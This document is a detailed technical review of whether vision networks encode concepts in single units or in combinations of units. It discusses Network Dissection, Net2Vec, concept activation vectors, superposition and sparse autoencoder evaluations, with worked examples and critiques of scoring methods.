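Some of this is due to the cutoff. It lets through 0.5% of activations, and a conv5 map has 169 positions, so a filter marks fewer than one position per image on average. A filter for dogs will mark more than that on dog photographs, but its total number of marks is still small. The combination can use the marks of all 256 filters, or about 216 per image. A lower cutoff might have raised the scores of some images that scored zero, but with more false alarms.

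Other failures are harder to attribute to the cutoff. The best conv5 filter for trains is filter 96, but when Fong and Vedaldi sorted the images by how strongly they activated it, the first train ranked 27th. Zhou and colleagues' raters labelled filters from their top fifteen images, and anyone doing the same for filter 96 would not have connected it with trains. The images that best matched the learned combination mostly showed trains, with some buses and a washing machine.

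Fong and Vedaldi argue that researchers should judge an explanation on ordinary images as well as the most favourable. They ranked the images with a nonzero IoU and displayed one from each tenth of the ranking. For dogs and aeroplanes, the outlines from the combination made sense for most of these images, including one near the bottom, while those from the single filter made sense only for images ranked higher.

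### What the weights describe

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared each filter's weight in the combination, counting negative weights as zero, with the IoU it achieves alone. The two were significantly correlated for 82% of concepts at conv5 and 47% at conv1. Filters that detect a concept well alone therefore tend to get large weights, as one would expect if a combination builds on partial detectors.

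Even a weak correlation can count as "significant" here. With 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 passes the test they used, while conv1, with 64 filters, needs about 0.32. The figures therefore show that a relationship is common, not that it is strong, and part of the rise from conv1 to conv5 comes from the larger number of filters.

A concept's weights also work as an *embedding*, a set of coordinates that places similar concepts near one another. In the segmentation task, the vector closest to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), followed by "horse" and "muzzle". In classification, the closest were "muzzle" and "paw". This makes sense because outlining a dog requires features that distinguish its body from the background, many of which cats share, whereas classification can use anything that reliably appears with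 a dog.

Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors, in the manner of well-known experiments with word embeddings:

| Sum | Nearest concepts |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky (0.17), patio (0.10) |
| grass − green | earth (0.22), path (0.21) |
| tree − wood | plant (0.36), flower (0.29) |
| person − torso | foot (0.12), hand (0.10) |

The results are sensible, but most of the similarities are small. Among 682 random directions in a space with 256 axes, the closest to any given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.2. The first sum is therefore interesting because "sky" ranked first, not because of how close it was. These are also a few chosen examples, with no count of how often such sums fail.

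A single filter cannot support this kind of comparison because it has no coordinates to compare. However, *Net2Vec* is less suited to explaining individual filters. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) classes it as a method for comparing whole feature spaces, which "is not meant for component-level analysis".

### Testing whether a direction affects the output

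A good concept vector shows that the concept can be extracted from a layer. At about the same time, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues at Google (2017) developed a related method to find out whether the network's answer also depends on that direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, they collect example images of a concept, such as stripes, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random images. The *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the examples.

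For each photograph of a zebra, they then calculate whether a tiny step along this vector would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra". They measure the concept's influence as the fraction of these photographs for which the step would raise the score.

Training on a random set of images also produces a vector, so a single result proves little. Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They keep the concept only if the fraction consistently differs from one half.

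These vectors are harder to compare with single units than those of Fong and Vedaldi. The method flattens a convolutional layer into one long list, so each filter gets a separate weight at every position. For a layer the size of AlexNet's conv5, this would mean 43,264 weights instead of 256. Stripes in the upper left can then contribute differently from stripes in the lower right, so no single weight shows how much a filter matters.

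### Newer networks and one vector per image

AlexNet was already old when Net2Vec appeared. Mikriukov and colleagues made the same comparison on six later networks. YOLOv5, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. DETR combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Transformers have no filters in the usual sense, so they treated each entry of the vector that represents a patch as a unit. They then arranged each unit's values by the patches' positions in the image, which gave something like an activation map.

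They also changed the method by fitting vectors to one image at a time, and called these vectors *local concept embeddings*, or LoCEs. A single vector for "car" has to cover both cars that fill the frame and cars on the horizon, and it may average away the differences.

The table gives the average IoU in a deep layer of each network for 3,212 labelled examples of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. "Sixteen units" means Net2Vec with all but the 16 most important weights set to zero.

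| Network | Single unit | Sixteen units | All units (Net2Vec) | One vector per image (LoCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| EfficientNet | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| DETR | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ViT | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Swin | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The full combination outperforms the single unit in every network, by 0.14 to 0.37, so its advantage is not limited to AlexNet. The difference is smallest in Swin, but it grows to 0.34 in that network's last layer.

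The most striking row is ViT's, where sixteen units do hardly better than one, but all the units together do more than twice as well. Taken at face value, this means that ViT spreads its concepts over many more units than the convolutional networks do, and that it has no counterpart to the small groups of units that encode concepts in AlexNet.

That reading is less secure because the two studies handled the weights differently. Fong and Vedaldi trained new weights after reducing the number of filters, whereas Mikriukov and colleagues kept 16 weights that had been tuned to work alongside hundreds of others and deleted the rest. In an earlier layer of ViT, the 16 units even scored lower than the single unit, 0.19 against 0.22. Proper retraining should prevent this.

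The comparison also puts single units at a disadvantage. To treat all methods alike, Mikriukov and colleagues passed each unit's activation through a sigmoid and marked every position where the result exceeded ½, which means every position with a positive activation. Network Dissection keeps only the strongest 0.5% of activations. A unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to much else needs a cutoff of that kind to pick out the dogs, so the scores in the single-unit column might have been higher with one.

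The last column can't be compared fairly with the others, because each LoCE is tested on the image it was fitted to. It is meant to show how much a layer contains about the concept in that image. When the researchers averaged a concept's local vectors into one, the IoU fell to 0.29 in the same ViT layer and to 0.14 in Swin, well below Net2Vec.

Grouping similar local vectors suggested a reason. In YOLOv5 and DETR, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had groups only for near and middle-distance cars, possibly because their ImageNet training photographs mostly show objects close up. The vectors for cars, trucks and buses also overlapped, partly because "truck" covers everything from pickups to articulated lorries and some objects were mislabelled.

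These findings are a problem for both views, because if "car" is several clusters of directions, neither a single unit nor a single concept vector can encode it fully. Some of the variety comes from the backgrounds, however. A vector fitted to a cat on a sofa separates that cat from that sofa, and may do little to separate a cat from grass.

Vectors fitted to a whole collection of images can have the same problem. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, cut out objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using more than 50 concepts and seven networks. Net2Vec vectors and averaged LoCEs often depended on the background, and they did worse on some road scenes. A vector for "sheep" may thus include some weight for pasture, which improves its score on ordinary photographs but is not evidence of how the network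 encodes sheep. Training the vectors on random backgrounds partly solved the problem.

### Combinations without labels

All of these methods need somebody to name the concept in advance. More recent work looks for meaningful directions in unlabelled activations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) does this for several convolutional networks and leaves vision transformers to future work. The method can show that concepts lie along combinations of units, but its experiments use fewer directions than dimensions, so they don't test the case Fong and Vedaldi started from, in which there are more concepts than channels.

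Sparse autoencoders allow more directions than there are units. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) applied them to three vision transformers (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP). The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode human concepts as linear combinations of neurons, which is the current general form of the filter-combination view.

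To test whether a direction means something to people, the researchers had a language model describe it from captions of the image patches that activate it. A language model then used that description to predict the direction's activations on other images. More accurate predictions gave the direction a higher score, and the researchers checked this scoring method in a user study. The usual measures of quality, such as how few directions are active at once or how accurately they reconstruct the original activations, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Researchers can compare a combination with a single unit on the same IoU scale when concepts are labelled, but they don't yet agree on how to tell whether a direction found without labels matches a concept.

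## The case that units are mixtures of many features

On the mixture view, a layer has more features than units, so most units respond to several features, and most features are spread over several units. Elhage and colleagues show how this arrangement, called superposition, can work in very small networks. If a layer does have that many features, it makes sense to train a sparse autoencoder to find more directions than the layer has units.

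### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and the network would benefit from tracking three features: fur, wheels and windows. Each feature gets a direction of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two: (1, 0) for fur, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.87) for windows. When an image patch contains a feature, the layer adds that feature's direction to its activations. To read a feature back, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU).

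| Patch contains | Unit A | Unit B | Totals for fur, wheels, windows | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Windows | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The totals of −0.5 in the first three rows are *interference*. The directions aren't at right angles, so each feature changes the readings of the others. ReLU removes the interference completely when only one feature is present. With two features present, each of their readings drops to half its proper value, and with all three, the layer's output is the same as for an empty patch.

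Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in a patch with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average squared error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give fur and wheels a unit each and ignore windows. The network's best guess for windows is then always *p*, which gives an error of p(1 − p). For features present in 5% of patches, the error is about 0.004 with superposition and about 0.048 with the alternative, twelve times as much. For features present in half of all patches, it is 0.56 with superposition and 0.25 with the alternative. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3, so sharing units gives a lower error only when features are rarer than that.

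Elhage and colleagues let networks find such arrangements by training. Their model computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the values of the features, the columns of W are their directions, b is a list of constants, and the network learns W and b so that x′ matches x. They gave it five features of differing importance and two units. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never gained by representing more features than it had units.

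Neighbours in the pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so a feature of size 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's total, and ReLU lets this positive amount through. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats this positive overlap as the harmful kind of interference. The network can still remove it by adding a negative constant, which pushes small totals below zero so that ReLU cuts them off. It would probably need to do this often in a convolutional layer, because the outputs there can't go negative as units A and B do here.

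Two units also leave unusually little room for features. The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units, and in a layer of 256, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.06. A layer that size could hold far more than 256 features with little interference between any two. Still, Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their models to real networks.

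### How this differs from combining filters

Fong and Vedaldi's argument also starts from a shortage of channels, but their probes test for concepts that people chose, such as "sheep". The network need not have a separate feature for sheep, because "sheep" could be a useful sum of two clear units, one for farm-animal torsos and one for wool.

On the mixture view, features exist whether or not anyone has a word for them, and units look muddled because the network has compressed the features. Elhage and colleagues provisionally define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it shows how much more the mixture view assumes, since nobody can observe the larger network that the small one supposedly imitates.

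Researchers can test the extra assumption. If it is right, a muddled unit's responses should fall into a few clean groups. A method that uses no labels should also be able to recover the features, find more of them than there are units, and find the same ones each time. If superposition is common, it could also make two networks with the same features look different because they mix those features differently.

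### Units that respond to unrelated things

The cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 is the best-known polysemantic unit in a vision network. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show another, unit 233 in layer inception5a, which responds to dog noses and metal poles and perhaps also to boats. They used a later version of the network that added batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training. Cammarata now blames such units on faults in the old architecture. Adding batch normalisation evidently wasn't enough to remove this one, though a single unit is little evidence of how common the problem is.

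Black and colleagues also describe how later layers could use such units. Suppose one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Car wheels are the only feature that both respond to, so a later unit for cars can add their activations and apply a threshold that neither reaches alone.

However, a varied response is not always evidence of a mixture. Earlier methods of generating images to excite a unit tended to jumble everything it responds to into one picture. To prevent this, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took the images that most activated a unit in a version of AlexNet and grouped them into ten clusters. They then averaged 15 images from the middle of each cluster and used each average as a starting point for generating an image. For the "grocery store" output unit, this produced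 rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park.

Those pictures look very different, but they all show grocery stores, and training made that unit respond to all of them. Nguyen and colleagues also found several such *facets* in hidden units at every layer, with more in the higher layers. A hidden unit that responds to red and green peppers has several facets but one meaning, whereas the unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles seems to have two meanings. The method can't distinguish these cases because it returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, so a person has to judge whether the pictures show the same concept.

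### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

A less subjective approach is to see whether a unit's different responses come from different places. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for units in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, a later family of convolutional networks. They take the 100 images that activate a unit most, and for each image estimate how much every unit *i* in the layer below contributed to unit *k*:

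Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

A lower unit's contribution to unit *k* is its activation multiplied by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on unit *k*. Images with similar lists of contributions are grouped together, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. A new image goes to the group whose contributions most resemble its own.

The responses of one unit in ResNet-50 split into two groups, lipstick and boars. Another unit's responses split into two more closely related groups, white spots on dark round objects and on birds' wings. Other units responded to a single thing, such as lines or the structure of coral.

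To check the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered and used CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the crops were. Grouping by contributions gave more uniform groups than grouping by the whole layer's activations. The contributions include only what excited the unit, while the layer's activations also reflect whatever else is in the photograph. In their example, a unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, and two pictures of the same kind of horizon can have very different layer activations because of other objects, such as aeroplanes or boats.

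This is good evidence that some units combine separate streams of input. It does not show superposition, because a unit could respond to either lipstick or boars even in a layer with enough units for each feature to have its own. The grouping also depends on how CLIP measures similarity, covers only the strongest responses, and in the main experiments always produced exactly two groups, even for units with one meaning.

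### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

PURE keeps the units and sorts their responses. A sparse autoencoder replaces the units with a new set of variables, called *latents*, in three steps:

1. *Encode.* Multiply the layer's activations v by a matrix of learned weights to get one number per latent, and set nearly all of these numbers to zero. A common version keeps only the *K* largest.
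2. *Decode.* Give each latent a direction in the layer's space, multiply each direction by its latent's value, and add them up to get an approximation v̂ of the original activations.
3. *Train.* Adjust the weights over many images to make v̂ close to v. In the simplest version, training minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ|z|, where the z's are the latents' values and λ sets how strongly to favour small values and zeros.

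The set of directions is called a *dictionary*. If the layer's activations are sums of a few features at a time, as in the toy model, the dictionary should come to match the features' directions. The researcher chooses the number of latents, which is usually expressed as a multiple of the layer's width.

### Latents against raw units in CLIP

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder latents with the original units of CLIP. Their MonoSemanticity score measures how closely the images that activate a unit resemble one another. They rescale the unit's activations to between 0 and 1, then average the similarity of every pair of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. They measure similarity with another network, usually DINOv2.

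The table gives their results for CLIP's final output, which has 768 numbers per image. The autoencoder is nested ("Matryoshka"), which means its first few latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

| | Raw units | Latents ×1 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, DINOv2 as judge | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Best score, DINOv2 as judge | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
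| Average score, smaller CLIP as judge | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The latents score higher than the units at every size, and human judgments give the score some support. Pach and colleagues showed 71 online workers pairs of image sets and asked which set in each pair looked more focused on one thing. Each set contained the 16 images that most activated one unit or latent. The workers agreed with the score for 79% of the pairs, and almost always when the two scores were far apart.

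The raw units' scores are strangely uniform. They average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002, and the best of the 768 still rounds to 0.01. This is probably because a raw unit has some value for every image, so after rescaling, most images get a middling weight and the score ends up close to the average similarity of any two photographs. That would also explain why all the raw scores jump to about 0.48 with a different judge. A raw unit whose sixteen strongest images all showed parrots could still score 0.01, because thousands of weak responses would outweigh them. The comparison therefore mainly shows that latents, unlike raw units, are inactive most of the time.

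The raw units are also poor representatives of units in general. Pach and colleagues took them from CLIP's final output and from its *residual stream*, the running state to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream as an example of a space whose axes are not made special by anything in the architecture. Latents may be clearer than those axes without being clearer than the filters of a convolutional network.

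The column for latents ×1 is the most informative about superposition, and it provides some evidence against it. With as many latents as units, about 90% of the latents already score higher than the raw units. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing better directions that are rarely active together, which requires no extra features. However, this autoencoder reproduces only 67% of the variation in the activations.

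Latents can still be useful for controlling a model. Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, and prompted it to write a love poem. As they raised the value of a latent for pencils, the poem became more and more about pencils. They didn't try this with raw units.

### Latents against human labels

A similarity-based score can't show whether latents match the categories people use. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested for this match on CLIP and DINOv2 with two sets of labelled photographs. One set shows birds, labelled with 312 attributes such as belly pattern, and the other shows everyday scenes with labelled objects. The researchers counted a latent as present whenever its activation was above zero and compared its presence with each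 label.

In the main tests on CLIP, a group of up to three latents consistently matched a label better than the best single latent. Klotz and colleagues illustrate why with "striped belly", where one latent might respond to stripes and another to bellies. Even these groups matched labels much less well than a linear probe trained on the original activations. The latents therefore show the same gap between one unit and a combination that sparse autoencoders were supposed to close.

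They also edited photographs to change only one attribute, such as by adding spots to a plain breast or removing an umbrella from a street. A latent that tracks spots should activate when they are added. In one common type of autoencoder trained on the birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Some of those matches probably came from things that often appear with the attribute.

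Two of the four types matched the bird labels best with 512 and 256 latents, both fewer than CLIP's 768 output values. This fits poorly with the theory that features outnumber units, although 312 labels, all about birds, may not need a large dictionary.

Klotz and colleagues also tested the measures on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. Their own matching score fell sharply in both cases, but the MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all latents, hardly changed. Pach and colleagues designed that score to compare individual latents, and their study with people supports that use, but the average in the table above is weaker evidence than it looks.

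The evidence about raw units in DINOv2 is mostly indirect. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) presents a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINO, the family of self-supervised transformers that includes DINOv2, and reports that the directions spread over many units instead of lining up with single ones.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understand what six vision transformers have learned. They too tested latents instead of raw units, which they considered too polysemantic. They showed each participant images that strongly activate a latent, with the responsible regions highlighted. Participants then either clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new image or described the latent in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, 79.7 for CLIP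 and 71 for DINOv2.

People can therefore learn to predict many of the latents that Colin and colleagues selected, which were those that matter most for classifying images. The study can't show whether latents are easier to understand than units. It also gives a reason to distrust people's impressions, since participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents but predicted their locations worst.

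### Dictionaries that change between runs

If a layer has a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They then paired the directions from two runs to give the highest average cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the two sets were identical.

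For DINOv2, a standard autoencoder that keeps the *K* largest latents scored 0.54. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run. The average could also be 0.54 if every direction had drifted a little, but either way the dictionary isn't a reliable list of the network's features. In one case, the second most important direction for recognising rabbits had no good counterpart in the next run.

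As a remedy, they require each direction to be a weighted average of 32,000 typical points that summarise the activations, plus a small correction. This raised the stability score to 0.93, while the autoencoder explained almost as much of the variation as before (89.3% against 89.5%). One of the directions it found responds to barbers but not to their customers, and another responds to the shadows of dogs.

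Stability alone proves little, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would be perfectly stable. Some of the stability may also come from how the dictionaries are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each one begins as a copy of some of the typical points, so runs that share those points start with the same dictionary.

A test with known answers is more convincing. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a latent that signalled its presence. With DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% for the standard autoencoder to 94% for the constrained one. This gain is larger than it looks because always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set. But each autoencoder had as many latents as there were objects in the set, so the test shows that the constraint helps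 to separate features but doesn't show that real layers hold more features than units.

### How many features, and of what kind

Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary, and the results change with that choice, although the mixture view also implies that the number of features is a fact about the network. A larger dictionary may divide one concept among several latents (*feature splitting*), or a general latent may stop responding to certain cases because more specialised latents respond to them instead (*feature absorption*). Klotz and colleagues list both among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. A dictionary with ten times as many latents as the layer has units is therefore no evidence that the layer has ten times as many features as units.

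A defender can reply that these are faults of the tool, and that better autoencoders will settle on the right number. The measurements so far give this mixed support. In the toy model, features that are rarely active can have directions nearly at right angles. But when Chiaburu and colleagues compared three types of autoencoder on vision transformers, the sparser dictionaries tended to have directions further from right angles. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the theory, although their measure depends on the most similar pair of directions, so a single near-duplicate can give an otherwise good dictionary a poor score.

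Other researchers doubt that features are directions at all. If they were, scaling up all of a layer's activations should strengthen a feature without changing what it is. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network began to classify it as a cheetah. They propose describing a network by regions of its activation space in which the same later units are active. *Into the Rabbit Hull* instead proposes that DINO's activations are blends of typical examples, which would make a concept the region around an example and a direction only an approximation of it. The evidence for this is still preliminary.

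## What a gap between single-unit and combined scores can show

Under all three positions, a combination of units should usually match a concept better than the best single unit does. Merely finding a positive *single-unit gap* (the combination's score minus the best single unit's score) therefore can't settle the dispute.

If a probe had unlimited labelled images and its training always found the best weights, the gap could never be negative, because a single unit is a combination with one non-zero weight. The gap would be zero only if adding other units from the layer to the best one didn't improve the score at all. AlexNet's conv5 has 255 other units, so a gap of exactly zero would be very surprising. Real probes have limited images and imperfect training, which adds another possible source of the gap.

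*Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats a linear classifier's accuracy as a measure of how fully a network has encoded a concept. On that reading, a gap for "dog" means the layer as a whole encodes more about dogs than its best dog unit does. The gap doesn't show how the rest of that information is arranged across units, because very different arrangements can produce the same gap.

### Two layers with the same gap

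A combination of units can score higher than any single unit even when each unit perfectly detects a part of the object. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels, and one unit marks only the 40 pixels of its head while another marks only the 40 pixels of its legs. Each unit has an IoU of 1 for its part ("head" or "legs") but 0.4 for "dog". A probe that gives both units a weight of 1 marks 80 of the 100 pixels and scores 0.8 for "dog", so the gap is 0.4.

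In a hypothetical layer, dogs raise the activations of two units, A and B, above a resting value of 1. Warm-coloured backgrounds raise A and lower B, and cool-coloured backgrounds do the opposite.

| Pixels | Number | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog, not registered by the layer | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Warm background | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cool background | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
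| Everything else | 9,700 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With its best cutoff, between 1 and 2, unit A marks 80 dog pixels and 100 pixels of warm background. The overlap with "dog" is 80 pixels and the combined area is 200, so the IoU is 0.4. Unit B also scores 0.4, but its false alarms are cool backgrounds. The sum A + B, with a cutoff of 3, marks only the 80 dog pixels and scores 0.8. The gap is again 0.4, but here dogs lie along A + B and warmth along A − B, the diagonals between the units.

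Someone who labelled the head and leg units one at a time would understand that layer well and would only have to add that dogs have heads and legs. The same person would describe unit A as responding to dogs and warm backgrounds, and might never notice that the layer keeps the two apart. (This layer doesn't involve superposition, because it has only two directions, at right angles, in two units.)

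Further measurements can tell the layers apart:

| Measurement | Head and leg units | Units A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a unit's marks that fall on the dog | 100% | 44% |
| Share of the dog that a unit marks | 40% | 80% |
| Best match between a unit and any concept | 1.0 (head or legs) | 0.56 (A with warm, B with cool) |
| Weights in the dog probe | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Best matches after a 45-degree rotation | dog 0.8, head 1.0 | dog 0.8, warm 1.0 |

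Exclusivity and coverage, in the top two rows, are the easiest to test because they need only the dog labels that the researcher already has. The head and leg units miss most of the dog but never activate where there is no dog, while A and B detect most of the dog but also activate in many places where there is none.

However, false alarms alone don't prove that a unit mixes unrelated things, so the researcher has to check what they are. If Fong and Vedaldi's filter for farm-animal torsos were scored on sheep alone, it would have many false alarms, but nearly all of them would be on similar-looking animals.

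Sparsity, meaning how few units receive sizeable weights, can't separate these examples because both probes weight two units equally. It is more useful in a wide layer of, say, 256 units, where a probe that detects dogs by combining their parts needs perhaps a dozen. A random direction would give some weight to nearly all 256, and its 16 largest weights would account for only about a third of its squared length. Segmentation scores for objects in *Net2Vec* peaked at 16 filters, so by this test the objects look more like assemblies of parts than like random directions.

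Rotation is a fair test only when it covers many concepts at once. Turning the axes by 45 degrees produces a dog axis in both layers, so a better match for "dog" alone shows little. In the layer with the head and leg units, the same rotation removes the leg axis, since legs now appear only at the low end of an axis that is high for heads. The layer with units A and B gains clean axes for both dogs and warmth and loses nothing. Such a gain across concepts would be evidence that the units were the wrong axes to inspect.

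### A ceiling set by the scoring rule

Part of a gap can come from how Network Dissection turns activations into outlines. The papers do not report the ceiling derived here, which follows from the method's published rules by simple arithmetic.

Let the whole image collection contain N pixels, of which a concept covers a fraction p. The cutoff leaves a unit with about 0.005N marked pixels. Its overlap with the concept therefore can't exceed 0.005N, and the combined area can't be smaller than the concept itself, which is pN. For any concept that covers more than 0.5% of the pixels,

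IoU ≤ 0.005N / pN = 0.005 / p

The limit is approximate because enlarging the activation maps moves the edges of the marked areas slightly. It also applies to Fong and Vedaldi's scores, although these count only the images that contain the concept. Fong and Vedaldi set each cutoff using all the images, so a unit's marked area would total no more than 0.005N even if all of it fell on images with the concept.

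| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU for one unit | Share of marks that must be correct to exceed 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% (an average colour) | 0.055 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

The last column uses Bau and colleagues' cutoff for calling a unit a detector and assumes that all of the unit's marks count towards its score. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises that cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that few units pass it even in the most interpretable network. The criticism is fair for small concepts, where a unit can pass with 88% of its marks outside the concept. But if a concept covers at least 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can pass, however well it tracks the concept.

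Colours are the clearest case. Bau and colleagues gave every pixel in Broden one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers one eleventh of all pixels, and no unit can reach an IoU above 0.055 for a colour of that size. Fong and Vedaldi's best conv1 filter for "red" has an IoU of 0.10, so red can cover at most 5% of the pixels. If it covers 4%, the filter's score is 80% of the maximum possible.

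A combination can pool the areas that many filters mark, so 19 filters with no overlap could cover an average colour completely. Suppose four filters each mark a different quarter of a red area and make no mistakes. Together they score four times as much as any one of them, although each is as good a red detector as the rule allows. The fourfold gains that Fong and Vedaldi report for colours are therefore weak evidence that single filters encode colours badly. The ceiling may also help explain why colours needed 128 filters to reach their best segmentation score.

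It explains much less about objects. An average object label appears in 491 of Broden's more than 60,000 images, so it would cover less than 1% of all pixels even if the object filled all of those images. The ceiling for such an object is at least 0.6, far above what single filters achieve. Only objects that fill much of many photographs, such as walls or sky, are likely to be limited by it.

The classification task has no cutoff, so it has no such ceiling. Combinations still outperformed single filters on average in that task, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the gap.

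Classification creates a different problem for single units, because the probe receives only each filter's average activation over the image. Suppose a small dog raises a filter's activation to 10 at two of conv5's 169 positions, and grass raises it to 0.2 everywhere else. The dog adds about 0.12 to the filter's average and the grass adds about 0.20. A probe that also receives a grass filter's average can subtract the grass's contribution, so its score for "dog" will rise even though the grass filter contains no information about dogs.

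### Weights that cancel instead of detecting

In a more exact version of this example, unit C responds to dogs and to grass, and unit D responds only to grass.

| Patch | Unit C | Unit D | C − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a bare floor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on grass | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grass without a dog | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bare floor without a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No cutoff on C alone classifies more than three of the four patches correctly, and D alone is no better than guessing, but C − D gets all four right. Adding a dog to a patch raises C by 1 and leaves D unchanged, yet the probe's weights on them are 1 and −1, so the size of a weight doesn't show how strongly a unit encodes dogs.

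The *encoding direction* is the change in the layer's activations when the concept is present, which for dogs is (1, 0). The *decoding direction* is the list of weights that best recovers the concept, which for dogs is (1, −1). Grass adds (3, 3) to the activations, but the decoding direction is at right angles to that change, so grass doesn't affect the weighted sum.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, analysed this problem in brain recordings, where researchers often treated large classifier weights as a sign that a brain area was involved in a task. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

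A positive weight can also mislead. In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the average signal of channel 1, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition. Channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04, but its noise is related to the noise in channel 1. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and the correlation rises to 0.92. The gap between the best single channel and the combination comes entirely from a channel with no information about the condition.

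Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the encoding direction from the weights. For a single concept, each unit's entry is

covariance of the unit's activation with the probe's output / variance of the probe's output

where the output is the weighted sum before any sigmoid. For the four patches, this gives 1 for unit C and 0 for unit D, as it should.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* explains that the decoding direction shows where in an image a concept is present, whereas the encoding direction should be used to find out how the network's output changes when there is more or less of the concept.

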